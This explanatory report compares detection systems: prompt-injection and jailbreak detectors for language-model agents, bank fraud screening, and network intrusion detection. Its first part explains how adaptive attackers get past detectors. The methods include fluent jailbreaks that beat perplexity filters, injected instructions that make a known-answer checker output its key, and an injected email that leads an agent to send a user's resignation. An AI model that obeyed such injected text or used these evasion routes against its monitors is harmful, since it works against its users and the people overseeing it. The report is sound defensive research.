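Many of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo tests read like notes that an event organiser or an internal system might leave about a routine procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector shown such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging many harmless documents.

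Office documents are full of instructions. A calendar entry may include a request to confirm with the organiser, and an expenses form may include an instruction to send a copy to the finance team. Whether such an instruction is malicious depends on who wrote it and whether the user would want the agent to follow it, and neither may be clear from the wording.

Suppose 3% of a company's harmless documents contain requests that the detector scores at least as high as the attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack will then flag at least that 3%. If the company's agents read 50,000 documents a day, the detector will raise about 1,500 false alarms a day. If five of those documents are attacks and the detector catches them all, about one alarm in 300 will be real. A more accurate detector would help only if it could distinguish the attack from those harmless requests.

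Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on labelled attacks to separate harmless prompts from known jailbreaks or injections. Google has not disclosed how Model Armor works. The study shows directly that classifiers trained on labelled attacks fail against this kind of search, but it did not test a detector that had learned only from normal data.

It does give some reason to expect that such a detector would fail too. The search only needs a score to optimize, and an anomaly score would work as well as a classifier's. Text that resembles an ordinary office note is also close to what an anomaly detector would learn to treat as normal.

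However, the search shaped these inputs to fool classifiers, and some might be unusual in a particular company. If hardly any of the company's documents give instructions to an AI assistant, an anomaly detector with a narrow baseline could catch those that do. The attacker would then have to search again, using the new detector's score. We can't tell from this study how long that would take or how often it would work.

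### Fluent jailbreaks and the perplexity filter

An attacker doesn't need to be sophisticated to beat a perplexity filter. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against five kinds of jailbreak. On the Vicuna model, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG, which adds gibberish suffixes, from 80% to 3%. But PAIR succeeded 69% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 75%, with or without the filter.

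PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo both use a language model to write the jailbreak, so the text is fluent whether or not there is a filter. Lin and colleagues adapted both attacks to the defence, and the adapted versions succeeded against the filter at exactly the same rates as the originals.

The filter also did little against SAA, which combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. SAA's success rate fell from 89% to 88% on Vicuna and from 90% to 73% on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues' windowed filter did much better against SAA, but the filter here scores the whole prompt at once, so the long, readable template probably hides the suffix. Scoring the prompt in windows would fix that but wouldn't help against PAIR, whose prompts contain no stretch of nonsense to detect.

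### MTK's test by its own designers

MTK, the detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, did much better in an adaptive test by its designers, Zhang and colleagues. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. The attacker looked for suffixes that would make the model comply while keeping its hidden states close to those of harmless prompts. MTK caught 76% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors that use a model's internals, each tested against a version of the attack adapted to it, caught between 0% and 28% on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna.

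Zhang and colleagues also report an average detection rate of 85% on Llama-2, across three versions of the attack with nine settings each. The average is raised by six of the 27 combinations, in which MTK flagged every prompt but the attack never jailbroke the model. A real attacker would abandon those settings. MTK's lowest detection rate for any combination was 29%, but only 21% of the prompts in that combination worked.

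A more useful figure is the share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection, which they calculate as

$$\text{share that work undetected} = \text{success rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

The highest estimated share of attempts on Llama-2 that both succeeded and escaped detection was 19%, based on a success rate of 75% and a detection rate of 75%. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one undetected success in five attempts. The formula assumes that MTK is equally likely to catch prompts that work and prompts that don't. If the prompts that work tend to look the most harmless, the true share is higher.

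The 85% may also be optimistic for other reasons. The attack was a modified GCG, a type of attack that Nasr and colleagues call unreliable on text. Because MTK ranks neighbours, and the attacker can't calculate how a small change will affect a ranking, the attack had to target a rough substitute for MTK's score. A search that tries whole sentences and uses the real score would avoid this problem. In the image experiments, the dropout detector also seemed to withstand Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack, but not their second.

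Zhang and colleagues compare MTK with the other detectors using a threshold set on the curated Dolly prompts, which causes too many false alarms with real users. A threshold that caused fewer false alarms would let more attacks through. An attacker might not even need to adapt, because MTK missed nearly all the recorded SAA prompts on Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a stronger attack.

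### Disturbing a prompt to see if the model refuses

Lin and colleagues designed their own detector, which uses no baseline of normal prompts. It assumes that most small changes to a working jailbreak would make it fail, because attackers usually go through many failed versions before they find one that works. The detector adds noise to the numbers that represent a token in the prompt, and flags the prompt if any of the noise it tries makes the model refuse to answer. Such noise seldom makes the model refuse a harmless request.

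The researchers used some attack data to develop the detector. To speed up the search for suitable noise, they studied 30 known jailbreaks, six from each of the five methods they also used in the test.

Without adaptation, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the detector 26% of the time on Vicuna, 10% on Llama-2 and 29% on Qwen2.5. After it was adapted to attack the model with the detector running, the rates rose to 33%, 17% and 30%. The adapted version of PAIR succeeded at most 4% of the time. With no detector, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded between 31% and 75% of the time, so the detector cut its success by about half. The detector flagged no more than 2% of harmless prompts, though these came from standard test collections rather than real users.

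Adapting could have had little effect because the detector is robust or because the attackers were weak. The paper does not describe an attack that searches for jailbreaks that still work with noise added. That would be the natural way to test whether all jailbreaks are fragile or only those that existing methods find.

The detector also requires a lot of computation. It stops early only if the model refuses, so it uses all its allowed runs of the model on nearly every harmless prompt. With the limit that caught about 90% of jailbreaks, this adds about 50 runs per harmless prompt.

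### Why known-answer detection fails by design

Known-answer detection also tests what an input does rather than what it looks like. The operator gives a second language model an instruction such as "repeat this code and ignore the text below", followed by the document to check. The code is a random string called the secret key. If the model repeats the key, the document passes. Otherwise, the model has presumably followed an instruction hidden in the document, so the operator rejects the document.

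Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that an attacker doesn't need to guess the key, which would be impractical because there are about eight billion strings of seven letters. The key is in the same text as the injected instruction, and the method works only if the model follows injected instructions. An attacker can therefore use such an instruction to make the model give the answer that counts as safe.

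Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the probability that the checking model follows the operator's instruction despite the injection, and $\varepsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the injection. An attacker who ignores the detector escapes with probability $\varepsilon_1$. One who exploits this flaw escapes with probability

$$P(\text{missed}) = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

Suppose the model follows the operator 25% of the time, the injection 70% of the time, and neither 5% of the time. The detector then misses 25% of ordinary attacks and 95% of adapted ones. If the operator retrains the model to follow injections more readily, so that the figures become 2%, 97% and 1%, the detector misses only 2% of ordinary attacks but 99% of adapted ones. Retraining makes the detector look much better in a test with recorded attacks, but slightly worsens its performance against an attacker who understands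 it.

DataSentinel, a well-known version of the method, uses this kind of retraining, and its developers had reported near-perfect accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues attacked it with text they wrote by hand, without automated search. DataSentinel detected between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the seven injected tasks, and 54% for the seventh, summarising text, which its developers had used in training. Compared with the model it started from, the retrained model was only about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one. Nasr and colleagues also defeated DataSentinel, using an attacker model that learned from repeated attempts.

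Another defence they broke, MELON, also needs no labelled attacks. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions again, something other than the user's request must have prompted them. With Llama-3.3 as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when MELON's design was secret, and 95% of the time when the design was fully known.

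### How strong the attackers were

The adaptive tests differ so much that their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Detector | Who ran the test | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four input detectors | Nasr and colleagues | The detector's score and up to 800 tries | 71–94% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MELON | Nasr and colleagues | Full knowledge of the method | 95% succeeded on Llama-3.3 |
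| DataSentinel | Choudhary and colleagues | The design, but not the secret key | 1–13% detected for six of seven tasks |
| Perplexity filter | Lin and colleagues | Fluent attacks | No effect on PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo |
| MTK | Its designers | Full knowledge, but an indirect attack on the score | At most 19% of attempts worked undetected on Llama-2 |
| Noise detector | Its designers | Existing attacks rerun with the detector in place | 0–33% succeeded |

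The two detectors that held up best were the only two tested by their own designers. Designers know their detector well and may try hard to break it, but they have less reason than outsiders to keep trying after a few attacks fail. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK independently, but they used only recorded jailbreaks. Both detectors' good results against adaptive attacks therefore still need confirmation from independent researchers who want to break them.

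Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detection methods that use a model's internal states, on 2,000 prompt injections for each of two models. They replaced some failed injections with versions adapted to fool the model, but the attacker never saw a detector's score. Their results therefore apply to attackers who adapt to the model but not to the detector.

Even these attackers caused problems for some detectors. On the Qwen model, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.90 on failed injections but only 0.64 on successful ones. Attention Tracker showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 on failed injections and 0.95 on successful ones. It measures whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, which is closer to what an attack has to achieve. An average over all injections can hide this difference, which matters because an operator mainly needs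 to catch the injections that work.

### Why most attacks can fail against a broken defence

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. They knew how the defences worked, received feedback on each attempt, and were not penalised for failed ones.

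The defences included a trained text classifier from Microsoft, a probe called TaskTracker that reads a model's internal states, and a language model that judged each email. On some levels, participants had to get past all the defences at once.

Participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) report in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* that 0.814% of submissions fully succeeded in the first phase and 0.337% in the second.

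The defences look weaker if we count teams instead of submissions. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, on the level where its message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to get past the text classifier eventually did. The figure was 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences together. Across all levels of the first phase, successful teams averaged 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge.

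If every submission had an independent 0.814% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 56% after 100 tries and 98% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, because teams learn from their failures and differ greatly in skill. But these figures show how a defence can stop more than 99% of submissions and still lose to most attackers who persist. A team that fails 199 times before finding an email that works has a success rate of 0.5%, but its rate from then on may be close to 100%, because it can send the same email to many users.

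The success rate per submission also depends on how people spend their time. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard running, compared with 9.3% without it. The difference probably arose because different people attempted the two challenges, or because they had more practice when they started one of them, since a detector is unlikely to help attackers.

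The email contest also shows that testing a detector on recorded attacks can reveal little about how it will perform against attackers who adapt to it. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the judge on 25,323 first-phase submissions that had made the assistant try to send an email. It caught 99.4% of them and raised no false alarms on their artificial harmless emails. Yet during the contest, about a third of the teams that faced the judge on the profit-forecast level with GPT-4o-mini had beaten it.

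A detector trained on one round of attacks may not work on the next. Hashmi and colleagues trained a text classifier to predict which submissions would fully succeed. Its F1 score was 0.167 on other submissions drawn from the same mix. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score was zero, and choosing the best threshold with hindsight raised it only to 0.024.

Some of the results favour the defenders. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the submissions that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed. Making an attack harder to detect seems to have made it less effective.

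In the second phase, the organisers improved several defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then managed to beat all the defences together when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. That phase lasted only five weeks, and the organisers had changed so much at once that we can't tell which improvement mattered. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Combining defences clearly makes an attack harder, but these results don't show how much harder it would be for an attacker with more time.

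In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how repeated attempts affect attack success. In 21 scenarios, language models attacked other language models that had no memory of earlier attempts. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first try, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 tries. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so much of this increase could come from repetition rather than learning.

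In both this benchmark and the email contest, attackers could fail repeatedly without consequences. If each failure had cost $5, the average successful team in the email contest would have spent about $445 before getting past the classifier and $2,530 before getting past the judge. To impose such a cost, an operator has to notice failed attempts and connect them to the same attacker.

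## Fraud and intrusion detection in daily use

Banks can already cancel a stolen card as soon as a purchase looks wrong, so an attacker who fails once may be unable to use the card again. Their detectors also face real attackers, who have money at stake and choose their own methods. But banks and security teams know only about the attacks that somebody noticed, whereas researchers running an experiment know how many they sent.

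### One card payment

Suppose a customer mostly buys groceries and train tickets, and her median purchase is £25. At 2:10 one morning, someone uses her card number to order a £640 phone from an online shop. Banks keep the details of their systems private, so the figures below are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. The shop's bank sends the customer's bank a request with the amount, the type of shop, the country and some information about the device. The customer's bank has a second or so to answer.
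2. The bank checks that the card is valid, that nobody has reported it stolen and that the account has enough money.
3. It compares the purchase with the customer's baseline. Most purchases are small and a few are very large, so the bank uses the logarithm of the amount. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.9, then £640 is $\ln(640/25)/0.9 = 3.6$ standard deviations above her median. She has also never used this device.
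4. It combines these facts into a score.
5. It applies rules that its staff have written. One rule might block any purchase from a device that has tried five different cards that night, whatever the score.
6. It approves the payment, blocks it, or asks the customer about it through an app, a text message or a telephone call.

A simple way to compute the score is to start with the odds that any card payment is fraudulent and multiply them by a ratio for each fact $x_i$:

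$$\text{odds}(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \text{odds}(\text{fraud}) \times \prod_i \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{fraud})}{P(x_i \mid \text{honest})}$$

About 0.016% of card payments in the euro area, or one in 6,250, were fraudulent in the first half of 2025, according to central bank figures in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Suppose that 60% of frauds and 3% of honest purchases come from an unfamiliar device, so that such devices are 20 times as common among frauds. If the payment's amount is also 15 times as common among frauds, and its type of shop 6 times, the three signs together raise the odds of fraud by a factor of 1,800, to 0.288, which is a probability of about 22%.

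The purchase is still probably legitimate, so blocking it outright would usually be a mistake. But the expected loss is about £143, and asking the customer costs very little. If she says she didn't order a phone, the bank refuses the payment, cancels the card and records the purchase as a fraud.

This calculation treats the facts as independent. But thieves who spend a lot also tend to buy electronics, so multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Banks therefore train classifiers on past payments, because classifiers can learn how the facts are correlated.

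### How much of this is anomaly detection

The denominator of each ratio describes honest behaviour, and the bank can estimate it without any examples of fraud. Estimating the numerator requires labelled frauds. A pure anomaly detector uses only the denominator, so it would give a high score to a customer's first purchase from a violin maker. If such purchases are equally rare among thieves, the ratio is 1 and the purchase doesn't help the bank distinguish fraud from honest use.

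Most banks combine rules, trained classifiers and anomaly scores, so their systems are only partly unsupervised. They have little reason to avoid labels, because customers supply so many. UK banks confirmed 3.8 million cases of fraud on cards and accounts in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, their trade association.

According to the same report, banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. For cards alone, its figures imply that the share prevented rose from 61% in 2016 to 69% in 2025. UK Finance does not break down the prevented sum by method, so the figures don't show how much was due to anomaly detection. Some of it may come from one-time passcodes, lists of stolen card numbers, or customers phoning to report lost cards. The total also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a thief tries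 the same £500 purchase three times, a bank could record either £500 or £1,500 of prevented fraud.

In the report's joint foreword, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that monitoring how people behave can expose subtle anomalies even when the password is correct. That is plausible, since a thief may type or move around an app differently from the customer. But the companies give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they have a commercial interest in the claim because both sell fraud-detection technology.

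### What makes a stolen card hard to use

Each customer has a separate spending baseline, much of which outsiders can't see, so a thief with 10,000 stolen card numbers doesn't know which customers regularly spend £640 on electronics. In the network experiments, an attacker could learn the detector's baseline by watching a few dozen packets of ordinary traffic.

The bank may also cancel a compromised card before a criminal uses it. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them.

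After a fraudulent payment is approved, criminals still need a delivery address for the goods or an account to receive the money. They often use money mules, people who let others move money through their accounts. Banks can therefore check the receiving accounts for fraud too. An account that normally receives one salary a month looks unusual when it receives eight transfers from strangers and sends them all abroad within an hour. UK Finance reports that intelligence sharing helped to disrupt 12,438 mules in 2025.

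Thieves can still respond by stealing less from each card. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record. UK Finance says that criminals now have to target many more people to steal the same amount, and attributes the smaller losses to passcodes and stronger identity checks. Losses per case would also fall if thieves had learned to keep their purchases small enough to look ordinary, and the totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

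Card fraud cost about 5.7p for every £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016. A bank can refund losses of this size and keep operating, so its detector doesn't have to stop every attack, whereas a detector guarding a military network has no such margin for missed attacks.

### When the customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money, and so doesn't have to imitate the customer's normal behaviour. The payment comes from the customer's own phone, with the right password and probably the usual typing rhythm.

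These scams account for a growing share of losses. The table combines UK Finance's annual figures with figures for the first half of 2026 from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Percentages in brackets show the change from a year earlier.

| UK payment fraud | Without the customer's permission | Customer persuaded to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, 2025 | £703m (−5%) | £576m (+19%) |
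| Confirmed cases, 2025 | 3.81 million (+11%) | 248,000 (+7%) |
| Average loss per case, 2025 | £184 | £2,324 |
| Losses, January–June 2026 | £344m (−2%) | £316m (+22%) |
| Confirmed cases, January–June 2026 | 1.64 million (−17%) | 138,000 (+25%) |

Persuaded payments made up 35% of the losses in 2020 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

The rest of Europe shows a similar split. The European Union's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion the year before but still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. They found that strong customer authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity, still works against the frauds it was designed to stop. It does not stop fraud in which customers are tricked into making the payment themselves. Bank transfers accounted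 for €2.5 billion of the losses and cards for €1.3 billion, according to Payment Expert (2025), and manipulated customers made more than half of the fraudulent transfers by value. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) explains that in card fraud, the fraudster usually places the order.

Some scams also gradually shift the customer's baseline. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that "may not appear unusual", which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. A victim might send £50, then £200, then £800, then £3,200. By the last payment, the recipient is familiar, which many systems would reasonably treat as a good sign. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average, of about £640 each. The effect resembles the gradual poisoning of the Abilene traffic detector, although the criminal may be building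 the victim's trust without thinking about the bank's software.

Business accounts are also hard to monitor because large payments to suppliers are routine. A £30,000 payment that would stand out on a pensioner's account may be one of several that a building firm makes that week. Businesses suffered 68% of the losses from invoice scams, in which a criminal sends false bank details for a real bill.

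Banks have had some success by checking facts outside the customer's baseline. A UK bank can compare the name a customer enters for a transfer with the name on the receiving account, which helps when a criminal diverts a payment meant for somebody else. In 2020, such diversions, including invoice scams and impersonation of bank staff, made up over half of losses from payments that victims were persuaded to make. By 2025, their share was under a quarter. UK Finance also credits warnings and publicity campaigns for the fall. But the name check is little use when the victim wants to pay a fake investment firm and has its correct account name.

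Bank staff sometimes have to question customers to detect fraud. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid roofers £16,000 went to a British bank branch to withdraw or transfer a further £15,000 for guttering work. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. Paying a builder in two instalments is ordinary, so the account records alone would have shown little sign of fraud. According to UK Finance, such calls prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

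Information from other companies could help in a similar way. UK Finance complains in its *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) that much of the manipulation takes place on social media and other platforms, where it is "invisible to our sector". Mobile networks have begun sending banks signals that can indicate a scam in progress. UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to help pay for fraud prevention, so it has an interest in stressing where scams begin. But its point about detection is sound, because a bank that sees only the payment cannot find evidence that exists only in the earlier conversation.

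### Why few networks relied on anomaly detection

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection was common in intrusion research but rare on working networks, where nearly all detectors looked for signatures of known attacks. They argued that intrusion detection is harder than the problems on which machine learning had done well.

Intrusion detection has less room for error than product recommendation or spam filtering. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, and a spam filter can let through some spam without much harm as long as it doesn't delete real mail. But a missed attack can compromise a whole network, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Because attacks are rare, analysts spend nearly all of that time on harmless traffic. If each alarm takes 20 minutes, 1,000 false alarms a day would keep 42 analysts busy for eight-hour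 shifts.

The variety of normal traffic makes intrusions harder to detect. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic properties of a network, such as how much data it carries and how long connections last, can change enormously within seconds or hours. One employee starting a backup may send more data than the rest of the office combined. They thought averaging over longer periods could help by smoothing out such bursts, but it also hides attacks that take only a few packets.

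They also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. A detector might report that a computer in the accounts department has contacted 14 servers it has never contacted before. An intruder might be exploring the network, but the annual audit might also have started, or somebody might have installed a new printer. The alarm is correct in that the behaviour is unusual, but the analyst still has to find out what it means. The answer may depend on local policy, since a university may tolerate file-sharing that a bank forbids.

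A card issuer can check whether an unusual payment is fraudulent by asking the customer, who knows whether she made it. Few people could say whether they made a particular network connection, because software makes most connections in the background. Card payments are also far more alike than network connections, and a bank has millions of confirmed frauds to learn from. These differences probably explain much of why similar methods worked better against fraud than against intrusions.

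Sommer and Paxson thought deliberate evasion mattered less in practice. They acknowledged the research on it, but noted that exploiting a detector's weaknesses takes time and skill. Most attackers were looking for any vulnerable machine, so they could move on to an easier one. On this view, operators did not adopt the detectors mainly because of problems with ordinary traffic, rather than because of evasion.

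Testing was also a problem because researchers had few realistic public datasets, and many used simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999. The same collection was still in use in 2022, when the ADBench benchmark included web and mail connections from it.

### What has changed since 2010

Sommer and Paxson advised designers to look for a narrow kind of attack and to understand why a detector works, instead of searching for anything unusual. Many detectors now in use are closer to what they advised. A common one checks whether an employee has logged in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time, such as London at nine o'clock and Singapore an hour later. An analyst can tell immediately what such an alarm means, although the employee may just have been using a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

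After a strange login, a company's system can ask the user for a second proof of identity, much as a bank asks a customer to confirm a payment. The user then resolves most false alarms without an analyst. Security products can also combine an anomaly score with other evidence, so that a strange login counts for more if the same computer has just run a suspicious program.

Encryption now hides the contents of most web traffic, so a detector that counts bytes, as PAYL did, would get little more than random numbers. Defenders rely more on records from individual computers, which describe an attack more directly than traffic does. These records show what started each program, whose account it ran under, and which files it opened.

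An intruder who knows about the distance check can still evade it by connecting through a machine in the victim's own city. These detectors also work only where somebody collects the records.

### Intruders with a valid password

Many intruders log in with a stolen password and use the same tools as the company's administrators instead of bringing in malicious software, a practice known as living off the land. Windows, for example, comes with programs for running commands on other computers, listing accounts and copying the database that holds everyone's passwords. An administrator may have good reasons to do all of these.

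An intruder who uses an administrator's account is carrying out a mimicry attack, and often an easy one. Wagner and Soto needed a computer search to find a sequence of system calls that would look normal. The intruder can do many useful things that are already in the baseline, without adding other actions to disguise them.

Suppose a company has 40 administrators, and its detector raises an alarm when one of them connects to a machine for the first time. Administrators cover for each other and set up new equipment, so this happens 60 times on an ordinary day. An intruder who reaches three new machines adds three alarms to the 60, and the analyst has no obvious way to tell which three came from the intruder.

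The company can improve its chances of detecting an intruder by changing what counts as normal. If it requires all administration to go through two particular computers, an administrative connection from anywhere else breaks a rule and should be rare when there is no attack. It can also create an administrator account that nobody is supposed to use and leave its password where an intruder would look. Any login to that account deserves attention. The account has no normal activity for an intruder to imitate, but an intruder who suspects a trap can avoid it.

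*Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, published in 2024 by American, British and other allied cyber agencies, recommends keeping detailed records where an intruder can't alter them and maintaining baselines of what users, administrators and programs normally do. The agencies advise anomaly detection even though these attacks are meant to look normal, because they consider signatures even less useful when the tools are legitimate and there may be no malicious file to recognise.

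The same year, American agencies and their allies described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the networks of American infrastructure companies. The group relied heavily on valid accounts and built-in tools. It had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years.

### How intrusions come to light

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients. In the cases it investigated in 2025, intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In 2015 the median was 146 days, according to a summary by Fixed Intel.

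Fixed Intel reports that victims discovered 52% of the break-ins themselves and learned of another 34% from outsiders. The rest presumably include cases in which the criminals revealed the break-in by demanding a ransom. According to longform.social, the median time to discovery was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did.

Outsiders tend to get involved only when the victim has failed to notice an intrusion, so their cases are likely to include the better-hidden intruders. The gap between nine and 25 days therefore doesn't mean that a company with its own detection team would have saved 16 days in each case.

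The 52% figure covers anything noticed by anyone in the company, including an employee who noticed a missing file, and it includes signature alarms as well as anomaly scores. We therefore also can't credit anomaly detectors with the 52%.

Better detection probably explains some of the fall since 2015, but ransomware has also become common, and a criminal who locks a company's files wants to be noticed. Suppose a year's investigations cover five spies, who stayed for 60, 100, 146, 300 and 500 days. The median is 146. If the next year has five spies who stayed just as long, and also four ransomware gangs who stayed for 3, 4, 5 and 6 days before demanding money, the median falls to 60 even though no spy was caught faster.

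Mandiant sees a similar division among real attackers. Criminal groups go for immediate damage, while spies and malicious insiders try to stay as long as they can. Spies often hide in edge devices, such as the routers and VPN servers that connect a company to the internet. These devices typically lack the usual monitoring software, and long stays of this kind were common enough to raise the median length of stay in 2025 (Mandiant, 2026).

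An attacker on a device that sends no data to the detector doesn't have to evade detection. A better model of normal behaviour on office computers would not help detect this attack. The laboratory experiments don't cover this case, because every attack in them passes through the detector being tested.

### Attacks assisted by AI

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using software in which an AI model runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose its next step. Security testers developed this software to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

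The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks differ from earlier ones in speed, cost and persistence. The software searches exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and runs without rest.

For now, this makes the attacks easier to detect. The NCSC called the activity noisy, as one would expect from a program that tries everything. A program that tests 10,000 possible weaknesses in ten minutes sends about 17 requests a second, and even a crude detector that counts failed requests should notice that.

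The agency warned that future tools might prioritize stealth. An attacker could slow the same search to 20 requests an hour, but it would then take three weeks and lose much of its speed advantage. That may not matter to someone who can search hundreds of networks at once, since the software needs no supervision.

Sommer and Paxson worried little about evasion because it took time and expertise. If AI tools can greatly reduce the need for both, that reason weakens, and the laboratory results on adaptive attackers become a better guide to what a company should expect. The NCSC said that the tools currently give a typical attacker no new abilities, and it did not report that attackers were already using AI to imitate normal behaviour.

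### Attacks that nobody counted

A detection rate requires the total number of attacks, and a live system never has it. Let $C$ be the attacks that the defender caught, $K$ those that got through and came to light later, and $U$ those that nobody ever noticed. Then

$$\text{recorded rate} = \frac{C}{C+K}, \qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{C}{C+K+U}$$

The 70% rate for UK banks is measured in pounds and counts only recorded fraud. If thieves had taken another £300 million unnoticed, the true rate would be about 63%.

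For stolen cards, $U$ is probably fairly small because the payment appears on a statement and the customer has good reason to complain. The bank will usually refund the money. A £4 charge may still escape notice, and the trend towards smaller thefts makes this more likely.

Scam counts depend on when victims realise what has happened and whether they report it. UK Finance records a loss in the year someone confirms it, which can be years after the first payment, so some of the investment fraud in the 2025 figures dates from earlier years. The count also depends on the refund rate. Victims of purchase scams, who pay for goods that never arrive, got back 29% of their money in 2020 and 78% in 2025. Recorded cases roughly doubled over the same period. Some of that increase may come from people who would once have written off the loss without telling the bank.

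Different fraud counts can move in opposite directions. UK Finance recorded 17% fewer cases of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the National Fraud Database received over 220,000 cases in the same months, its highest for any first half, driven by account takeover and identity fraud. The two sources cover different organisations and offences, so both can be right, but someone could easily cite only one to argue that detection was improving or failing.

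Intrusions are much harder to count than fraud. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the company receives no monthly statement that would reveal the theft. Undiscovered intrusions are missing from both the total count and the median length of stay, so five years of statistics omitted Volt Typhoon's longest stays.

Better detection can look worse, because the median stay goes up if investigators start to examine edge devices and find intruders who have been there for a year. The rise from 11 to 14 days could mean that spies are hiding better, that investigators are finding more of them, or both. Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample, since they are mostly organisations that discovered a problem and could afford to hire help.

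Reports of attacks also take time to arrive. On 3 November 2026, officials were saying that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September.

One could try to estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two sources. Suppose a group of companies finds 40 intrusions, outsiders report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they find 40% of all intrusions, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different cases, which would leave 42 unnoticed.

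Biologists use this method to count fish, but it assumes that the two sources are independent. An intruder who hides well from the company is probably also hard for outsiders to spot, so the true number would be higher than 100. The error is largest for the best-disguised attacks, which matter most here.

A company can avoid the problem by hiring testers to break into its network without warning the security staff. It then knows how many attacks there were and how many its detectors caught. The result applies only to attackers as skilled and patient as the testers, who usually have a few weeks and a contract that forbids damage.

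## Attack detection in live language-model services

UK banks publish yearly totals for the fraud they stop and the fraud they miss. Companies that run language models describe their defences and sometimes give test results, but these descriptions don't include yearly totals for the attacks stopped and missed in live traffic. Few of the defences they describe resemble an anomaly detector.

### The layers that companies run

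Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, includes an agent that can click and type on web pages for its user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to ignore injected instructions, monitors for attacks, and has the agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Users can also run the agent without logging in to their accounts, which limits what it can reach. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

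OpenAI looks for weaknesses in its agent using a language model trained to attack it. In one test, this model wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks the model finds.

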